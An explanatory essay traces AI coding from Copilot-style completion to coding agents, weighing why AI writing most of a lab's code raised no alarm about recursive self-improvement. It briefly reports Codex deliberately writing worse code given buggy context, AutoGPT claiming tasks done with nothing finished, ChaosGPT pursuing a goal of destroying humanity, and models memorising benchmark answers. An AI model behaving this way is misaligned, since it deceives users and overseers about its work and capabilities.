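# How AI coding grew from autocomplete to autonomous agents without a moment of alarm

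## The self-improvement threshold and the argument that no single moment marked it

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which are then better at building the next. Writers on AI have discussed it since the 1960s, mostly as a future event and often as a dangerous one. Between 2021 and 2026, part of it became ordinary office work. In 2021, AI tools finished lines of code for programmers. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by the AI company Anthropic, reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, the month before the essay was published. No release in between became generally accepted as the start of the process, and none was followed by general alarm. One explanation is that the change came in steps too small to stand out.

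### From Good's machine to a disputed threshold

The idea goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines", and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, connects the passage to current talk of self-improving AI, which he regards as speculative. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, with fixing the meaning of the newer term "recursive self-improvement" in 2001 and 2007. He used it for improvement that raises a system's capacity to improve, rather than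 its performance at a task such as chess. A program that gets better at designing programs might qualify.

Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. If it was not, each generation would be harder to understand and correct than the one before, and people would have less time to do so. The start of the process therefore looked like the last good time to intervene.

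Definitions differ on where self-improvement starts. Good's definition requires a single machine with all-round superiority. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet". Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats self-improvement as a property of the whole research system, including human researchers, so it does not require full autonomy. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found the terminology used even more loosely, for everything from a model that revises its own draft to systems that conduct AI research. Nearly all of the papers concern bounded self-improvement, which is measured against a fixed outside test, and few concern the open-ended kind, in which the system also changes the test.

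People who agree on every fact can therefore disagree about whether AI has crossed the self-improvement threshold, the point at which its part in building AI is large enough to say that self-improvement has started. This disagreement makes it harder for people to become alarmed at the same time.

### What an alarm does

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that a fire alarm creates common knowledge. Everyone knows it has gone off and knows that everyone else knows, so each person can leave without looking foolish. The alarm is rather poor evidence of a fire, and Yudkowsky could not recall ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding that there was a fire. Smoke from under a door is better evidence, yet people file out for an alarm and hesitate at smoke. A well-known experiment with a smoke-filled room found this hesitation.

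An alarm moment is an event after which many people accept, and know that others accept, that a danger point has been reached. This requires more than many people having the same belief. Suppose every engineer in a laboratory privately thinks that a line has been passed. They may all be right and still keep quiet, because none knows what the others think. More evidence would not necessarily help, since they already have evidence for their belief.

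Yudkowsky predicted that no such moment would come for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that matches people in every area, and wrote that "the smoke under the door is always going to be arguable". He expected this because of a selection effect, in which AI's first impressive feats tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers learned much more about how far narrow methods could go in chess than about progress in AI. AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, impressed Yudkowsky more because its methods were more general. But anyone could still claim publicly that Go had turned out to be easier than expected, and nobody could disprove it.

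He also listed the signs that leading researchers had said would persuade them: seeing how to build AGI with current tools, no longer finding their own work difficult, and being impressed by how clever the machine seemed in conversation. He thought that anyone who waited for those signs would be waiting until very near the end.

Yudkowsky's argument concerns AGI, so applying it to AI-written code takes an extra step. More importantly, it doesn't depend on progress being slow. Computers beat human champions at chess and Go in public matches on known dates, and neither of these abrupt advances raised a general alarm. If Yudkowsky is right, a sudden crossing of the self-improvement threshold could have caused just as little alarm. His essay therefore offers an alternative to the idea that gradual change explains the lack of alarm, though it is easily mistaken for support for that idea.

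People may still be able to prepare for the lack of a clear alarm. One reader commented on the essay that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them to, and suggested that a society might likewise choose a semi-arbitrary advance in AI ahead of time and train itself to respond. This is the idea behind a tripwire, a condition written down beforehand that is meant to trigger a response when met.

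### The gradualness explanation

In February 2026 the policy writer Dean Ball, in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, called the automation of AI research probably the most important thing that would happen in AI over the coming year. He also found it frustrating to discuss, because it was unlikely to happen "in one recognizably discrete event" and in an important sense was happening already, almost entirely behind closed doors. Ball was making a forecast. Turned into an explanation of the missing alarm, the thought runs like this:

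1. AI's role in building AI grew in small steps.
2. People judged each step against the one before.
3. People react to the size of a step more than to the level it reaches.
4. So no step raised alarm.

The argument also assumes that each step was too small to frighten people on its own. Even then, it only rules out alarm caused by a sudden jump in AI's abilities. An accident or a leaked memo could still raise an alarm on a day when those abilities had not changed.

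The nature of AI research gives Premise 1 some support. Ball describes the research as mostly a grinding pursuit of small gains in efficiency. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, likewise attribute the field's long-run efficiency gains largely to many incremental changes that add up. Machines can take over such work piece by piece. But the lack of one great moment does not establish that the steps were small. Genewein and colleagues suspect that AGI would bring a series of transformative changes rather than a single leap when it arrives. Such a series would have no single decisive moment, but its steps could still be large, and the gradualness explanation needs change that is closer to continuous.

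Premise 2 is true of only some people. An engineer who tries every release compares it with last month's tool. A legislator who looked at AI coding in 2022 and not again until 2026 compares a program that finishes lines with one that works unattended for hours, and so sees one very large step. If people stayed calm because the change was gradual, occasional observers should have been more frightened than daily users.

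The argument fails without Premise 3, which is a claim about human psychology that experiments can test. If people reacted to the level of AI capability itself, they would become alarmed once it was high enough to frighten them, however it got there.

Ball makes what sounds like the same argument with a comparison to cars. A bystander sees a Bugatti go past at 200 miles per hour and, a few minutes later, another at 300. The difference is huge to anyone inside the car, and a follower of motorsport knows that the second speed approaches a record, but the bystander may simply have seen two extremely fast cars. Ball argues that automation could similarly speed up AI progress dramatically without most of the public or most policymakers noticing. He cites an estimate from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a laboratory's human-led research improves efficiency by something like 400%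 a year. Automated researchers might raise that to 480%, to 800%, or, in an extreme case that Ball thinks unlikely, to 4,000%. Somebody who sees only that each new model beats the last would have trouble telling the first of these scenarios from the second.

Yet an extra hundred miles per hour is a large step. The bystander misses it because both speeds are too fast to judge by eye, and a speed gun would show him the difference. The gradualness explanation describes people who saw the measurements every day and stopped reacting to them. So the comparison illustrates poor measurement, which is a different reason for the lack of alarm than a series of small steps.

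Ball then imagines that the second car can now fly, and the bystander notices at once. Ball expects people to overlook more of the same but notice a change in kind. Coding agents edit files, run commands, read the results and continue until they judge the task done. An important question for the years 2021 to 2026 is whether these agents were more of the same, like the faster car, or a change in kind, like the flying one.

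### The heap

Even if the change was gradual, it does not follow that there was no threshold to cross, as the ancient paradox of the heap, or sorites, shows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* starts from the fact that one grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain does not, two do not; if two do not, three do not; and so on, until a million grains do not make a heap, which is absurd. The argument relies on what philosophers call the tolerance of a vague word, meaning that if the word applies to a thing, it seems to apply to anything only slightly different.

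In the "forced march" version of the sorites paradox, a competent speaker has to say whether each pile is a heap, starting with one grain and adding one at a time. At every step the honest answer seems to be the same as the last one, so she is still answering "not a heap" when the pile is over her head. A person following AI news is in a similar situation, judging each new release of a coding tool and answering "not self-improvement yet".

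Most theorists of vagueness think the argument is flawed, but they disagree about where. Some hold that "heap" has a sharp boundary whose position nobody can know. Others hold that the word has borderline cases, where it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. On one influential theory of the second type, it is true that some grain turns the pile into a heap, but this is not true of any particular grain. None of these views implies that there are no heaps just because no boundary is visible. The parallel claim about AI would be that some release between 2021 and 2026 took the laboratories over the threshold, but that this is not true of any particular release.

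The comparison with the sorites paradox depends on two conditions. First, neighbouring cases must differ only slightly. Anthropic's own history of its work has just four stages up to 2026: people writing code by hand, chatbots whose snippets people copied, agents that edited whole files, and agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. The steps between these stages are large, so the paradox does not arise if the history is divided this way. Second, the description must clearly apply to the last case. People who think the threshold has not been reached deny that AI development has arrived at such a case.

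There may also be a sharp threshold that nobody feels. Burtsev's model contains one. It turns on a reproduction number,

R = χa / σ

where a is how much a gain in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity, χ (between 0 and 1) is the fraction of that benefit that survives review, testing and integration into a successor system, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. Above R = 1 each small gain sets off larger gains in later development cycles; below 1 its effects fade. The boundary is exact, but crossing it produces no jolt. Just above it, a small gain grows at a rate of roughly

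λ ≈ vσ(R − 1) / (1 + vσRτ)

where v is the pace of research and τ the delay before an improvement comes back as better research. At R = 1 this rate is zero, and it rises smoothly from there. With illustrative values of vσ = 1 per year, a delay of six months and R = 1.05, the rate is about 3.3% a year, and an extra gain would take some 21 years to double. Nobody would pick that out of an ordinary trend.

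More computing power or more researchers can also produce very rapid progress while R stays below 1. Burtsev concludes that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that the boundary has been crossed. The share of code that AI writes is not conclusive evidence either, because χ is low when a laboratory generates code faster than its staff can check it.

### Three separate questions

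"It happened so gradually that nobody noticed" contains three claims, and each can be false while the others stand.

A break in some measure between neighbouring releases would count against the view that the change was gradual, as would programmers at unconnected firms reporting the same abrupt change within a few weeks. Anthropic reports two bends in the amount of code that each of its engineers merged, one in 2025, when Claude began to run code as well as suggest it, and one in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. These bends are less abrupt than a jump, but they show that the increase was not even. The view that the change was sudden would be weaker if the supposed jump fell on a trend that was visible beforehand. The choice of scale affects how sudden the change looks, because a quantity that doubles every few months appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart but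 as a steep rise on an ordinary one.

Press coverage, polls, bills and programmers' own accounts from the time could each show that people noticed the change. Fortune (2026) was already calling Anthropic's June essay "now-viral" in its first report on it, which is evidence against the view that the public never heard. Surveys in which most people, or most legislators, did not know how much of the laboratories' code AI writes would suggest that the change went unnoticed. Awareness may well differ between engineers and everyone else. Noticing is also different from alarm, because millions of people can read the same essay without learning what the others thought of it.

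The change was slow and people stayed calm, but this does not show that gradualness caused the silence, because both could be true for unrelated reasons. The causal claim is weaker if people were just as calm about abrupt advances, or if those who looked only once in four years were no more frightened than those who looked every week. It is also weaker if those who stayed calm had considered the level AI had reached and judged it safe, since their reason would then have nothing to do with pace. The claim would be stronger if two groups knew the same facts about 2026, and the group that learned them all at once was alarmed while the group that learned them release by release was not.

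## Code completion and chat assistants, 2021 to 2024

AI's first large role in programming was code completion, in which a tool proposed the next few words or lines as a programmer typed, and the programmer accepted or rejected each proposal. Chat assistants, which spread from late 2022, wrote code in a conversation, but a person still had to copy the code out, run it and deal with whatever went wrong. If people stayed calm because AI could not yet do much, that reason was strongest in these years.

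### How code completion works

A language model handles text in small pieces called tokens, each a word, part of a word or a run of spaces. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats until it reaches a stopping point, such as the start of a new function. If the model has learned from enough public code, it can quite often complete a half-written function with usable code this way.

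GitHub Copilot, which made the technique popular, worked this way on the text just before the cursor. In *Is GitHub Copilot a blessing, or a curse?*, Howard (2021) describes typing the name of a function and a short note that it should write text to a file. Copilot showed the body of the function in grey, and he pressed Tab to add it to his code. Howard found this "quite magical", but noted that other AI programming tools had come before Copilot.

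Copilot did not run the code it proposed. GitHub warned that a suggestion might not compile and that the tool cut off any file longer than a few hundred lines, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Copilot, an AI Pair Programmer, Is Coming to VS Code/Visual Studio* (2021). Programmers rejected most suggestions. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), a review of later studies, gives an acceptance rate of 33% among more than 400 developers at ZoomInfo and about 30% in a study that GitHub ran with the consultancy Accenture.

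### Codex and the HumanEval test

Copilot ran on a version of Codex, a model from the AI company OpenAI, which later gave the same name to a coding agent. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI made Codex. The company took GPT language models with up to 12 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and trained them further on 159 gigabytes of Python code. The code came from 54 million public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work.

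The researchers wrote a test called HumanEval to measure the result. It has 164 small programming problems, each with a function's name, a description in English and an average of 7.7 automatic checks. One problem asks for the sum of all the odd numbers in even positions in a list. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because the model had been trained on much of GitHub, including published solutions to well-known puzzles. They graded each answer by running it against the checks. They found that the older method, which compared an answer's text with a reference solution, often scored wrong programs higher than right ones.

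The main measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes every check. Making exactly k attempts and looking for a success gives a noisy estimate, so Chen and colleagues generated more attempts than they needed (n = 200), counted the c correct ones and calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of possible choices in which all k attempts are wrong. The score for the whole test is the average over all the problems.

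Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a problem and 3 are correct. A single attempt picked at random is wrong in 7 cases out of 10, so pass@1 = 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. Of the 252 ways to pick five attempts, 21 contain only wrong answers, so pass@5 = 1 − 21/252 ≈ 0.92. Chen and colleagues show that the estimate is biased if the five attempts are instead treated as independent tries with a 30% chance each, which here gives 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83.

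Their main results on HumanEval were as follows.

| Model | One attempt | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Tabnine, an earlier completion tool (largest free model) | 2.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-J, an open model trained partly on code | 11.6% | 27.7% |
| Codex, 12 billion parameters | 28.8% | 72.3% |
| Codex-S, trained further on correct standalone functions | 37.7% | 77.5% |

GPT-3, OpenAI's general model from 2020, solved none of the problems at the first attempt. Codex looks like a leap from GPT-3, but more like the next step after GPT-J, which developers outside OpenAI had built without focusing on code in particular.

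Reaching the high figures in the right-hand column requires a way to identify a correct answer among a hundred samples. Codex-S solved 44.5% of the problems when the sample with the highest average probability was chosen, instead of one that passed the checks. A programmer using completion sees one suggestion and has no ready-made checks, so the left-hand column is closer to the experience of using the tool.

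The problems were also easy. Chen and colleagues expected a strong student who had just finished an introductory course to solve more of them than Codex could. They built artificial problems by chaining simple steps, such as converting a string to lowercase and then removing every third character. Each extra step cut Codex's success rate by a factor of two to three, whereas a person who can manage two such steps can manage ten.

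Scores on HumanEval then climbed quickly. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists a later OpenAI model at 47.0% and an open model at 69.5%, both with one attempt per problem. The best open model in *Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024) reached 79.9%. These scores left less and less room for improvement on the benchmark, although its problems each involved only a single function.

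### What OpenAI wrote about AI speeding up AI

The Codex paper has a long section on broader impacts, which covers over-reliance, misalignment, bias, jobs, security, the environment and the law. It does not raise the possibility that a model that writes code might speed up the development of better models.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the 2021 paper that introduced Codex, reported that the model produced worse code than it was capable of when the existing code contained subtle bugs, and that this gap grew with the size of the model. The paper warned that a much more capable model with the same fault might write code that looked good on careful inspection but did something harmful. Yet its discussion of the law compared Codex to the auto-complete in a document editor, where the finished work still belongs to its author.

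In an appendix on security, Chen and colleagues wrote that Codex could "accelerate some instances of machine learning development", since it was fairly good at routine machine-learning code. They worried about what people might do with the resulting systems, and did not describe a loop in which each model helps to build the next. Four of Chen's co-authors, Dario Amodei, Nicholas Joseph, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, had already moved to Anthropic, where Claude would be writing most of the code five years later.

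A year later, the idea had moved from an appendix to the abstract of *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, where Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) listed faster progress in technical fields, some of them potentially destabilising, among the risks of models like Codex. Their evidence was modest. Codex could write standard code, which a user could then adjust, for loading a well-known practice dataset, and they thought this might speed up model building. They also found limitations that explain why the risk was not yet urgent. Codex usually failed when a problem linked four or more variables, and it failed every test that involved coordinating several processes at once.

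### The launch of Copilot

Microsoft-owned GitHub announced Copilot on 29 June 2021 as an "AI pair programmer" that suggested whole lines or entire functions (GitHub, 2021). It was a preview open to a limited number of people. In GitHub's own test, Copilot correctly filled in the missing bodies of Python functions 43% of the time on the first try and 57% of the time within ten tries.

GitHub presented Copilot as a major step. Its chief executive, Nat Friedman, called it "a piece of the future" in a post that the blog roundup *GitHub Copilot* (2021) reproduced the same day. He told programmers on the discussion site Hacker News that AI would be the third revolution in software development, after modern programming tools and open-source software, and that the most common reaction inside the company was the exploding-head emoji. The press used more familiar terms, and The Next Web's *GitHub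 introduces an AI pal to help you code better* (2021) described Copilot as an autocompletion tool.

Programmers raised concerns within hours, and Visual Studio Magazine collected questions they had put to Friedman. They asked whether GitHub had the right to train on other people's code, and he replied that training on public data was fair use and that the output belonged to the user. They asked whether the tool would write security bugs, and he said he had seen no reports of any but wanted to guard against them. They also asked whether it might displace a large portion of developers, and he said he thought there would always be problems for humans to solve. None of the questions in the article was about AI building AI.

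A study from August 2021 found that 40% of Copilot's contributions in high-risk situations were vulnerable to attack, according to a commenter on *The Codex Skeptic FAQ*, a post on the forum LessWrong. That same month, Hackaday argued in *GitHub Copilot and the Unfulfilled Promises of an Artificial Intelligence Future* (2021) that Codex had no awareness of what it wrote, so a human would inevitably have to check it. Wikipedia's article *GitHub Copilot* lists concerns about security, licensing, and education.

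Cheating was discussed mostly as a problem of tests that no longer worked. *AI can now write its own computer code*, a New York Times story by Metz (2021), opened with a man giving Codex a job interview, using the sort of coding challenge that Google and Facebook set for applicants. Chen and colleagues had expected this, and thought employers might have to rethink how they screened programmers. The story's headline described the technology as good news for humans. OpenAI took the question of jobs seriously enough to plan a research programme on it, which Manning, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) set out in *Economic Impacts Research Agenda*.

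In *Some thoughts on GitHub Copilot* (2021), published in the newsletter Musings on computer systems, an engineer who had recently joined Anthropic was "underwhelmed" by the tool. Writing functions was rarely the hard part of the engineer's job, compared with designing systems, deciding what to build and debugging. Copilot could not see the rest of a project, so it was more like having Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, inside the editor. But the engineer distrusted this first reaction and thought Copilot was probably a big deal, since later versions would only be better. The engineer also thought cheaper software would probably lead to more software and more demand for programmers. The post does not mention AI improving itself, even though the engineer worked on language models and was thinking about how they would develop.

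### The people who named the loop

*The Codex Skeptic FAQ* was addressed to programmers who thought that code models would not affect their work soon, and argued that they were thinking linearly. It said that these models already made the engineers who built them slightly more productive, for instance when using an unfamiliar library, and that those engineers would use the extra productivity to make better code models. It concluded that any forecast of AI progress should include "this shorter loop".

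The commenters mostly accepted that the loop existed but doubted that it mattered. One expected OpenAI to gain far more from better training data than from engineers typing faster. Another said that many things might make programmers more productive, including drugs that sharpen the mind, and that it would be odd to say they all bring full automation closer. Someone defending the post conceded that talented engineers were probably not coding much faster yet.

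This exchange counts somewhat against the gradualness explanation, because these people had not become numb to the change. They considered the idea of self-improvement and judged the effect to be small. Going by the productivity figures that followed, they were right about 2021.

A second LessWrong post, *AI-Based Code Generation Using GPT-J-6B*, supports the opposite view. It discussed some early examples of code from GPT-J. Its author admitted that the examples were trivial but took them as "something of a fire alarm", and found it useful to remember that in 2012 they would have been shocking and seemed a sign that AGI was near. The post is a first-hand account of expectations shifting along with progress, since the author had to compare the present with nine years earlier, rather than with the previous model, to see how far things had come.

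The author also suggested writing down the symptoms of a scenario in advance, then assuming you are in it once enough of them appear. The oil company Shell credited this kind of planning with its quick response to the oil shock of the 1970s, and the author thought it might help an organisation notice a danger that builds gradually. But a warning has to be recognised by more than one person, and another commenter did not find GPT-J transformational, thinking it was just very good at searching Stack Overflow.

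In the longest comment in the thread, one user predicted that there would be no warning at all, for a reason unrelated to small steps. Most programming is maintenance, where a tool that is 99% accurate may still be nearly useless because a person has to check everything. But the code that trains a neural network can be only a few hundred lines long, and several famous advances came from changing one to three of them. An AI might therefore be hopeless at ordinary programming and still be able to improve its own learning algorithm, in which case "you may get no warning signs before that last 1-line fix". Instead, AI took over a great deal of ordinary programming first, so the warning signs that the user expected to be missing were visible.

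### The first controlled trial

The best-known number from the completion years comes from an experiment in May and June 2022. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, hired 95 freelance programmers through Upwork and gave 45 of them, chosen at random, access to Copilot. The other 50 could use anything except Copilot, including internet searches. Everyone had to write a toy web server in JavaScript that passed twelve automatic tests. Faster programmers earned more, from $20 for taking over two and a half hours to $160 for finishing within half an hour.

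Among those who finished, the Copilot group took an average of 71 minutes, 55.8% less than the other group's 161. About the same share of people finished in both groups.

The 95% confidence interval for the time saved runs from 21% to 89%, so the true effect could have been anywhere from moderate to very large. The task was also close to ideal for code completion because it was short, self-contained and of a kind common on GitHub. Peng and colleagues did not study code quality, and three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub.

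*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that every later study of a broader population found a smaller gain than GitHub's, and that the largest field experiment, at three organisations, found a gain roughly half the size. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), a randomised trial inside a company, developers with AI were about 21% faster. Gains of that size can justify a subscription, but they give little reason to fear that AI research is about to accelerate out of control.

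### Chat assistants and copy-and-paste

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A programmer could now describe a whole function in ordinary words and receive the code, usually with an explanation. The programmer copied the code into an editor and ran it. If it failed, they pasted the error message into the chat and tried the corrected version.

People new to AI coding saw this as more of a break than it was. A month after Copilot's launch, OpenAI had opened Codex to outside developers, described it as a model that turned plain-language commands into actions, and demonstrated it building a small space game. Some programmers were already copying code in and out of GPT-3 before ChatGPT made the practice easy and brought it to millions of people. Code completion continued, and in November 2023 GitHub moved Copilot itself to GPT-4, OpenAI's newer general model.

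The chat assistant did change who wrote the first draft. Completion tools filled in code as a programmer typed, whereas a chat model could produce nearly all the text while the person gave directions. By the summer of 2024, the programmer Steve Yegge had coined the name "Chat Oriented Programming" for this way of working. Willison, in *The Death of the Junior Developer*, reported Yegge's view that models had only recently become good enough for it, and found the method surprisingly effective on his own small projects. He also repeated a cautionary story in which GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, made a tempting proposal whose long-term damage only a senior engineer would have spotted.

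The user still did a good deal of work, but much of it, such as moving code between windows, running it and reporting errors, took little judgement. Coding agents later took over these tasks, once models were reliable enough to keep going without help.

Jobs were again the obvious worry. Mann's *AI Isn't Coming for Tech Jobs—Yet* opened with a question that anyone who writes code for a living had probably asked, which was how long it would be until an AI took over. Competitive programming added to the unease. In December 2022 DeepMind published results showing that its AlphaCode system performed at about the human level in programming contests, and Slashdot's *AI Learns To Write Computer Code In 'Stunning' Advance* reported them to programmers. Eighteen months earlier, the GPT-J post had described superhuman contest programming as an aim that had only recently stopped seeming ridiculous.

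O'Reilly's *Fearing the Wrong Thing* answered the worry about jobs with arithmetic. Its author estimated that programmers spend only 15% to 20% of their time writing code. If that is 20% and AI halves it, they get back about 10% of their working time, and most of them have more than enough to fill it. The same reasoning limits how much a chat assistant can speed up an AI laboratory. If coding takes up a fraction p of the work and becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

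1 / (1 − p + p/s)

times faster. With p = 0.2 and s = 2 the result is 1.11. Even if the code wrote itself instantly, it would be only 1.25.

Around 2024, a reader returned to the old LessWrong thread on GPT-J and wrote that pasting a bug report into an AI editor now often produced a working fix on the first try. The reader found it confusing that recursive self-improvement had not yet become critical. The formula partly explains this, because faster coding alone could not speed up the rest of the work. But the limit of 1.25 assumes that people still do the other four-fifths of the job at their old speed, and that portion includes finding and fixing bugs.

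## From failed early agents to working ones, 2023 to 2025

If coding agents were a change in kind, like Ball's flying car, they appeared about two years before they worked. Programmers could download one in the spring of 2023, but it seldom finished anything useful. Two years later, several companies were selling agents that fixed real bugs in large projects.

### The loop

A language model only produces text. In an agent, an ordinary program around the model carries out the commands that the model writes and returns the output to it. Together they follow a short procedure:

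1. Read the goal and the record of everything done so far.
2. Choose an action, such as searching the project, opening a file, changing some lines or running a command.
3. Run the action.
4. Add the output, including any error message, to the record.
5. Stop if the task looks finished or the budget has run out. Otherwise return to step 1.

A small bug in Django, a popular toolkit for building websites, shows the difference this makes. Its username rule was meant to allow only letters, digits and a few symbols, but it also accepted names that ended in a line break. The rule ended with `$`, which in Python matches both at the end of the text and just before a final line break. The fix is to replace it with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end.

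With a chat assistant, the programmer has to find the file and do all the copying and pasting. An agent can start from the bug report. It might search the project for the name of the rule, open the file, and run a two-line script to confirm that Django accepts "alice" plus a line break. It then changes the `$` and runs the script again to check that Django now rejects that input. The same file has a second rule with the same fault, so the agent fixes that too, runs the project's tests and stops. The programmer only has to write the request and read the finished change.

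### Why AutoGPT failed

The best-known early agent, AutoGPT, came out at the end of March 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4. Its creator, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards, put GPT-4 in a loop with access to web search, files and code. The user typed a goal, and the model wrote its own list of subtasks. Within about a month, more than 100,000 GitHub users had starred, or bookmarked, the project. One user named a copy ChaosGPT and gave it the goal of destroying humanity. It looked up the largest nuclear bomb ever tested and posted about it on Twitter, but got no further.

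AutoGPT did badly at harmless goals as well. It repeated searches, split tasks into ever more subtasks, or announced success with nothing finished, and the user paid for every call to GPT-4. Part of the trouble was arithmetic. If each step succeeds with probability p and the agent never repairs a mistake, a task of n steps succeeds with probability

P = pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a fifty-step task about 8% of the time. If it also notices and repairs 80% of its mistakes, its success rate per step rises to 99%, and it completes the same task about 61% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, because real mistakes are not independent. Still, steady improvement in single steps can look abrupt to someone who only checks whether the task got done.

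AutoGPT was especially poor at recovering from mistakes. The standard version of GPT-4 could process only about 8,000 tokens at once, roughly 6,000 words, so the record of earlier failures soon no longer fit. The model also had to write its commands in an exact format, and a small error could make a run fail. Goals such as growing a business gave it no way to check its work except its own judgment. Programming has an advantage because an agent can run the code and its tests to see whether they fail.

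### Real bugs as a test

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark from such checks. They began with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, from 12 popular Python projects, including Django. They kept those that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each human fix and kept the 2,294 problems where at least one test went from failing to passing.

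For each problem, the model receives the issue, usually a bug report or feature request, and the codebase as it stood before the fix. The average issue is 195 words long and the average codebase 438,000 lines. The model does not see the tests. It succeeds only if the tests for the fix now pass and it hasn't broken any that passed before. The human programmers' fixes changed an average of 33 lines in 1.7 files, so the hard part was often finding the right place to make the change. HumanEval did not test this, because its problems each asked for a single function.

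The best model in the original paper, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems. Claude 3 Opus, which Jimenez and colleagues added later, solved 3.79%. Neither model was working as an agent, because a search program chose files by matching words and the model had to write the whole fix in one go without running anything. At one typical setting, the search missed every relevant file in almost half the cases. More than half of Claude 2's patches could not be applied to the code. Showing Claude 2 more of the project lowered its score from 1.96% with 13,000 tokens of context to 1.22% with 50,000.

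An agent can look for the files it needs, and it finds out at once when an edit fails. In the spring of 2024, several of the same researchers released SWE-agent, which ran GPT-4 Turbo in a loop and gave it a few commands designed for a model, such as a viewer that showed a hundred lines at a time and an editor that rejected changes with syntax errors. The same model had solved 1.31% of SWE-bench when it wrote patches without searching for files or getting feedback on its edits. The software around it raised that to about 12.5%.

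Most later gains came from better models. Developers trained models to write commands that other software could read reliably, and let them work from a much longer record. They also used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model tries to fix a bug many times, a program tests each attempt, and training makes the sequences of actions that led to a pass more likely. Some of those sequences include a wrong turn and a correction, so the model also learns to recover from mistakes. Jimenez and colleagues had trained two smaller models to imitate finished human fixes, which contain no wrong turns, and each solved 0.7% of the problems.

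In August 2024 OpenAI released a cleaner version of the test, announced in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Software engineers had reviewed 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers assigned to each, and OpenAI kept 500 that looked fair. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable because the new version leaves out many nearly impossible problems.

| Date | System | Version | Solved |
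|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2, without a loop | Original | 1.96% |
| Spring 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo in SWE-agent | Original | 12.5% |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Verified | 33.2% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | Verified | 49.0% |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Verified | 62.3% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Verified | 74.9% |
| February 2026 | Best result so far | Verified | 80.9% |

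From August 2024 to August 2025 the Verified score rose by about 42 points, in three steps of 13 to 16 points each. The steps are not tiny, but none stands out from the others, which is decent evidence for the first premise of the gradualness explanation, at least for that year.

### Saturation, and what came after

The rise then slowed to six points in six months, mostly because few solvable problems were left. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests called a function by a name that the bug report never mentioned, so a correct fix under any other name failed. The flawed problems make up about 82 of the test's 500, so a model that solved all the others would score roughly 84%. The best models were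 already close to that score.

Some of the success also came from memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in at least one, its written reasoning drew on knowledge of Django's later release notes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only the reference number of the Django username bug, produced the bug report and the exact fix. OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026 and recommended a harder test.

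That test was Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, from September 2025, with problems that might take a professional hours or days. At launch every model scored below 25%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken, because some had tests that were too strict and others had tests so loose that an incomplete fix could pass. In July 2026 it withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied answers from the projects' own histories.

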